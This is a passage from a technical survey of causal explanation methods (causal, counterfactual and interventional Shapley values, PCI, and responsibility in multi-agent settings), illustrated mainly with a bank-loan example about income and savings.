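Therefore, 80% of people with a high income have high savings, compared with 20% of people with a low income. The bank rejects an applicant with a low income and low savings.

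In the program, the low income did not cause the rejection, because entering a different income on the form would not change the decision. In the world behind the data, whether income was a cause depends on the applicant. A responsive saver with a high income would have had high savings and got the loan, so income and savings are both but-for causes with responsibility 1. For a non-saver, only the savings are a cause. Among low-income people, 80% have low savings, and three-quarters of those are responsive savers, so the probability that income was a cause is ¾.

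If we treat income and savings as independent, we miss this indirect effect. We also test combinations that may be impossible, such as a responsive saver with a high income and low savings. These tests are misleading about what would have happened to the applicant, though they still show correctly that income makes no difference to the program, which will process such a form.

### Letting the effects spread

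With 1 for approval, the average output is 0.5. Interventional SHAP ignores the link between income and savings, so it gives income 0 and savings −0.5. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function to

v(S) = E( f | do(the features in S = the applicant's values) )

Here "do" means an intervention in the world, so fixing income also changes the distribution of savings. Setting everyone's income to low would leave 20% with high savings, so v({income}) = 0.2.

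| Order | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Savings, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The name "interventional SHAP" is confusing because that method intervenes only on the numbers entered into the program. Dominik Janzing and colleagues had argued for keeping those numbers separate from the features of real people when explaining an algorithm. Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop this separation, pointing out that a root cause with strong indirect effects otherwise gets no credit.

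Observational SHAP also gives income −0.15, but it would do so even if savings influenced income instead, say because interest on savings made up much of people's income. Setting income would then leave savings unchanged, and the causal Shapley value of income would be 0.

The method can also divide each score into a direct and an indirect part. All of income's −0.15 is indirect and all of savings' −0.35 is direct. An asymmetric version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives income −0.3 and savings −0.2. Heskes and colleagues say that which version to use may depend on the context, but they find a weakness in the asymmetric one. For example, a model might output 1 only if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, both features score ¼. If we then specify that the first feature comes before the second but has no causal effect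 on it, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

Causal Shapley values still compare the output with a population average. When features are independent, these values equal ordinary SHAP scores, so the good credit in the earlier loan example still has a score of +⅛.

### What would have happened to this applicant?

Another applicant has a low income but high savings, and the bank approves them. This person must be a constant saver, so income made no difference to the decision. The causal Shapley value of income is still −0.15, because it reflects the average effect of a low income across people.

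Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use everything known about the case. For a set of features Z, they define

effect of Z = E( actual output − output if Z had taken a random person's values )

The average covers random people and all background conditions that fit the observed facts. A feature's counterfactual Shapley value is the amount it adds to this effect, averaged over all orderings of the features.

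A random person's income is high half the time, and a high income would get the rejected applicant approved if they are a responsive saver, which has probability ¾. The effect of income alone is therefore 0 − ½ × ¾ = −⅜. The effect of savings alone is −½, and so is the effect of both together. Income adds −⅜ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, −3/16, or about −0.19. Savings get the remaining −5/16. For the approved constant saver, income scores 0.

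In an example from the paper, Alice gets a flu shot and then catches flu anyway. The shot never causes flu, so it can't be why she is ill, and its counterfactual score is 0. The older Shapley values give it −0.81. The minus sign may be informative about shots in general, since they make flu less likely, but it doesn't explain Alice's own illness, which is what she asked about.

Lee and colleagues keep Shapley's average over orderings of the causes, and their scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. They also use population frequencies, so an unusual cause can get more credit. They take two ideas from actual causation. The first is to focus on one event, with the background conditions fitted to it, and the second is that some effects appear only when several things change at once.

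Counterfactual Shapley values leave out the strict test of relevance and freezing, two important parts of actual causation. They require a score of 0 only if a feature could not have changed the outcome under any setting of the others. Good credit can change the outcome when the balance is high, so it counts as relevant, and its counterfactual Shapley value is again +⅛. The lack of freezing matters when the explanatory variables are Suzy's and Billy's throws. If each child is equally likely to throw, both throws get the same score, although only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

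Contributions can also cancel. Suppose one more unit of income directly lowers an applicant's rating by 1 but raises it by 2 through savings. Income contributes +1 per unit when it comes first and −1 when it comes last, so its average contribution is 0 even though its total effect is +1. Lee and colleagues suggest reporting the variance of the contributions as well as the average, which reveals the cancellation.

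They tested the scores on two image classifiers, one that read coloured digits and one that first converted them to grey. Observational Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional values differed, but they gave colour a nonzero score even for images of the digit zero, which were always white. The counterfactual ranges for those images included 0, as they should. The researchers had built the causal model that generated the images, so the test shows that the scores work when the model is right.

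### Designs, games and players who react

In verification, engineers check a system's design against a specification. They often know the causal model because it is the design itself. Baier and colleagues describe coverage, an early version of the but-for test in this field, in which engineers check whether changing one part of the design would violate the specification. Like any but-for test, it misses parts that have a backup.

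Their survey also distinguishes backward responsibility, for something that has happened, from forward responsibility, which measures power over what might happen. Shapley values can express both. Suppose a bank decides a case wrongly if the clerk enters the savings incorrectly or the loan officer misreads the result. Beforehand, only the two of them together can guarantee a correct decision, so each has a forward share of ½. If only the clerk then makes an error, the clerk alone could have prevented the wrong decision, so the clerk's backward share is 1 and the officer's is 0. Baier and colleagues suggest using forward measures to design a system and backward ones to debug it.

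The officer in this example does not react to what the clerk does. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study agents who do react to one another. These decision processes model several agents who act over time, each with limited information.

In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the man dies. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the man lives if we freeze the assassin's choice of the wine and move the antidote to the wine. But the assassin would have switched to poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. As with the impossible applicant, freezing one variable creates a course of events that the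 agents' own behaviour rules out.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start instead from a but-for cause. They keep an action in the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined course of events as in the actual one, and otherwise treat it as only part of the contingency. In the bodyguard example, this leaves the poisoning as the only cause.

Their measure of responsibility also corrects an odd incentive in the older measure. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would have tried again later if the first attempt had not been made. Preventing the death takes two changes, so the older measure gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of ½, while an assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. The new measure gives both 1 because it doesn't count changes to the agent's own actions in the contingency. It can also take a weighted average over all the causes an agent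 takes part in, much like the indices over minimal causes.

They simulated the card game Goofspiel, with 12 actions per game. In most games, the modified definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the players' information would have changed. Correcting this and a related fault changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the measure. The simulation shows how much the choice of definition affects the results, but the argument for the new definition relies on the examples.

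### Sampling contingencies

Urbaniak and colleagues keep the freezing of the modified definition but replace the search for one contingency that works with an average over many. They call their score probabilistic causal impact (PCI). For a yes-or-no outcome, the program estimates it as follows:

1. Draw background conditions from the causal model.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes the feature, and a set of other variables to freeze at their actual values.
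3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values, then again with alternative values.
4. Count a success if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second.
5. Repeat, then multiply the share of successes by the probability that a randomly drawn set of suspects includes the feature.

Suppose the suspects are income and savings, their three non-empty sets are equally likely, and nothing is frozen. For the rejected applicant, changing income alone succeeds 60% of the time, and changing savings alone or both together always succeeds. Income scores ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 1 = 0.53 and savings score 0.67. The 60% is lower than the earlier ¾ because step 1 draws from everyone, including constant savers, even though the applicant's low savings show that the applicant is not one.

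The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the configurations that make a feature an actual cause always contribute to its score. But a feature can also score without being a cause. Suppose the suspects are savings and the application's reference number, which affects nothing. Changing both together changes the decision, so the reference number scores ⅓. The Halpern–Pearl minimality condition would exclude it. Users of PCI can avoid this problem by drawing one suspect at a time, but then, if a customer has two sufficient reasons for rejection, both again score 0.

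Freezing does help with the bank that rarely checks women's credit. In a version with some randomness, Alice's credit scores 0.24 and her gender 0.21 if nothing is frozen. If the program may also freeze whether she failed a credit check, her gender scores 0.26 and her credit 0.20. (Under the paper's default definition, these should be 0.39 for gender and 0.30 for credit.) The ranking therefore depends on which variables the user allows the program to freeze.

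The paper also tests a chain with the same shape as income, savings and decision, but with continuous quantities. When all three equal 1 and their averages are 0.5, observational and causal Shapley values give the first two variables 0.25 each, while PCI scores the middle one slightly higher. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that Shapley averaging can't separate direct from indirect causes. But the first two variables tie only because the middle one has exactly the value that the first would predict. If it were 1.5, Heskes and colleagues' formula for such a chain would give the first variable 0.25 and the middle one 0.75. A better argument for PCI is that when all three variables equal their averages, the Shapley values are all 0, although the first variable still affects the second and the second still affects the outcome.

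On a family of test problems, exact enumeration of actual causes timed out at about 17 variables. The sampling program handled between 73 and 145 variables within an hour, depending on its settings. According to one part of the paper, it identified the right causes more than 85% of the time with up to about 60 variables; according to another, with up to 89. These problems suit sampling because once freezing a set of variables reveals a cause, freezing more never hides it, so small sets are enough. The researchers acknowledge that finding a rare contingency can take as much computation by sampling as by enumeration.

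In a simulated epidemic, PCI assigned lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, and lockdown scored higher in 18 of 20 runs. On a working house-valuation model, PCI spread responsibility over many variables, while SHAP concentrated it on a few. Nobody knows the correct attribution for that model, so this test shows only that PCI can run at that scale.

### What the causal model costs

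Each method needs to know more about the world than the one before it:

| Measure | Needs, besides the program and the population | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | nothing | 0 | −0.50 |
| Causal Shapley value | the average effect of income on savings | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | how this applicant's savings would have responded | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| PCI | a full causal model, and rules for drawing the sets | 0.53 | 0.67 |

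A table of customers alone can't supply this knowledge. The bank's data could look exactly the same if family wealth raised both income and savings, and income had no effect of its own. The causal Shapley value of income would then be 0 instead of −0.15.

An experiment that assigned incomes at random would measure the average effect, but not how each person responds. The results would be the same if 80% of people were responsive savers and the other 20% saved only when their income was low. The rejected applicant would then certainly be a responsive saver, and the counterfactual score of income would be −0.25. The experiment therefore narrows the score only to between −0.19 and −0.25. Without the experiment, and without assumptions about factors such as family wealth, the score could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.

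Lee and colleagues give a starker example with two populations. In the first, half the people have high savings only if their income is high, and the other half only if it is low. In the second, half always have high savings and half never do. Even a randomised experiment gives the same results in both. For someone with a high income and high savings, income was decisive in the first population and irrelevant in the second, yet its causal Shapley value is 0 in both. Lee and colleagues report counterfactual scores of ½ and 0, though their definition gives ¼ for the first. They also prove that, for yes-or-no variables, observational data alone provide no information about these scores.

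They report a range, calculated from the data and an assumed causal diagram. The range shows uncertainty that a single number would hide, but it still depends on the diagram. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead assume a particular class of causal models to determine what would have happened in a game with chance events. Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that are plausible according to their fitted program, and say their paper leaves open the existing question of whether the data can identify the right model.

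The bank can show that income has no effect on the program by running it again with only the income changed. But to claim that a low income contributed to the rejection by reducing the applicant's savings, the bank needs a theory of how its customers save, and the applicant may know better than the bank whether that theory fits.
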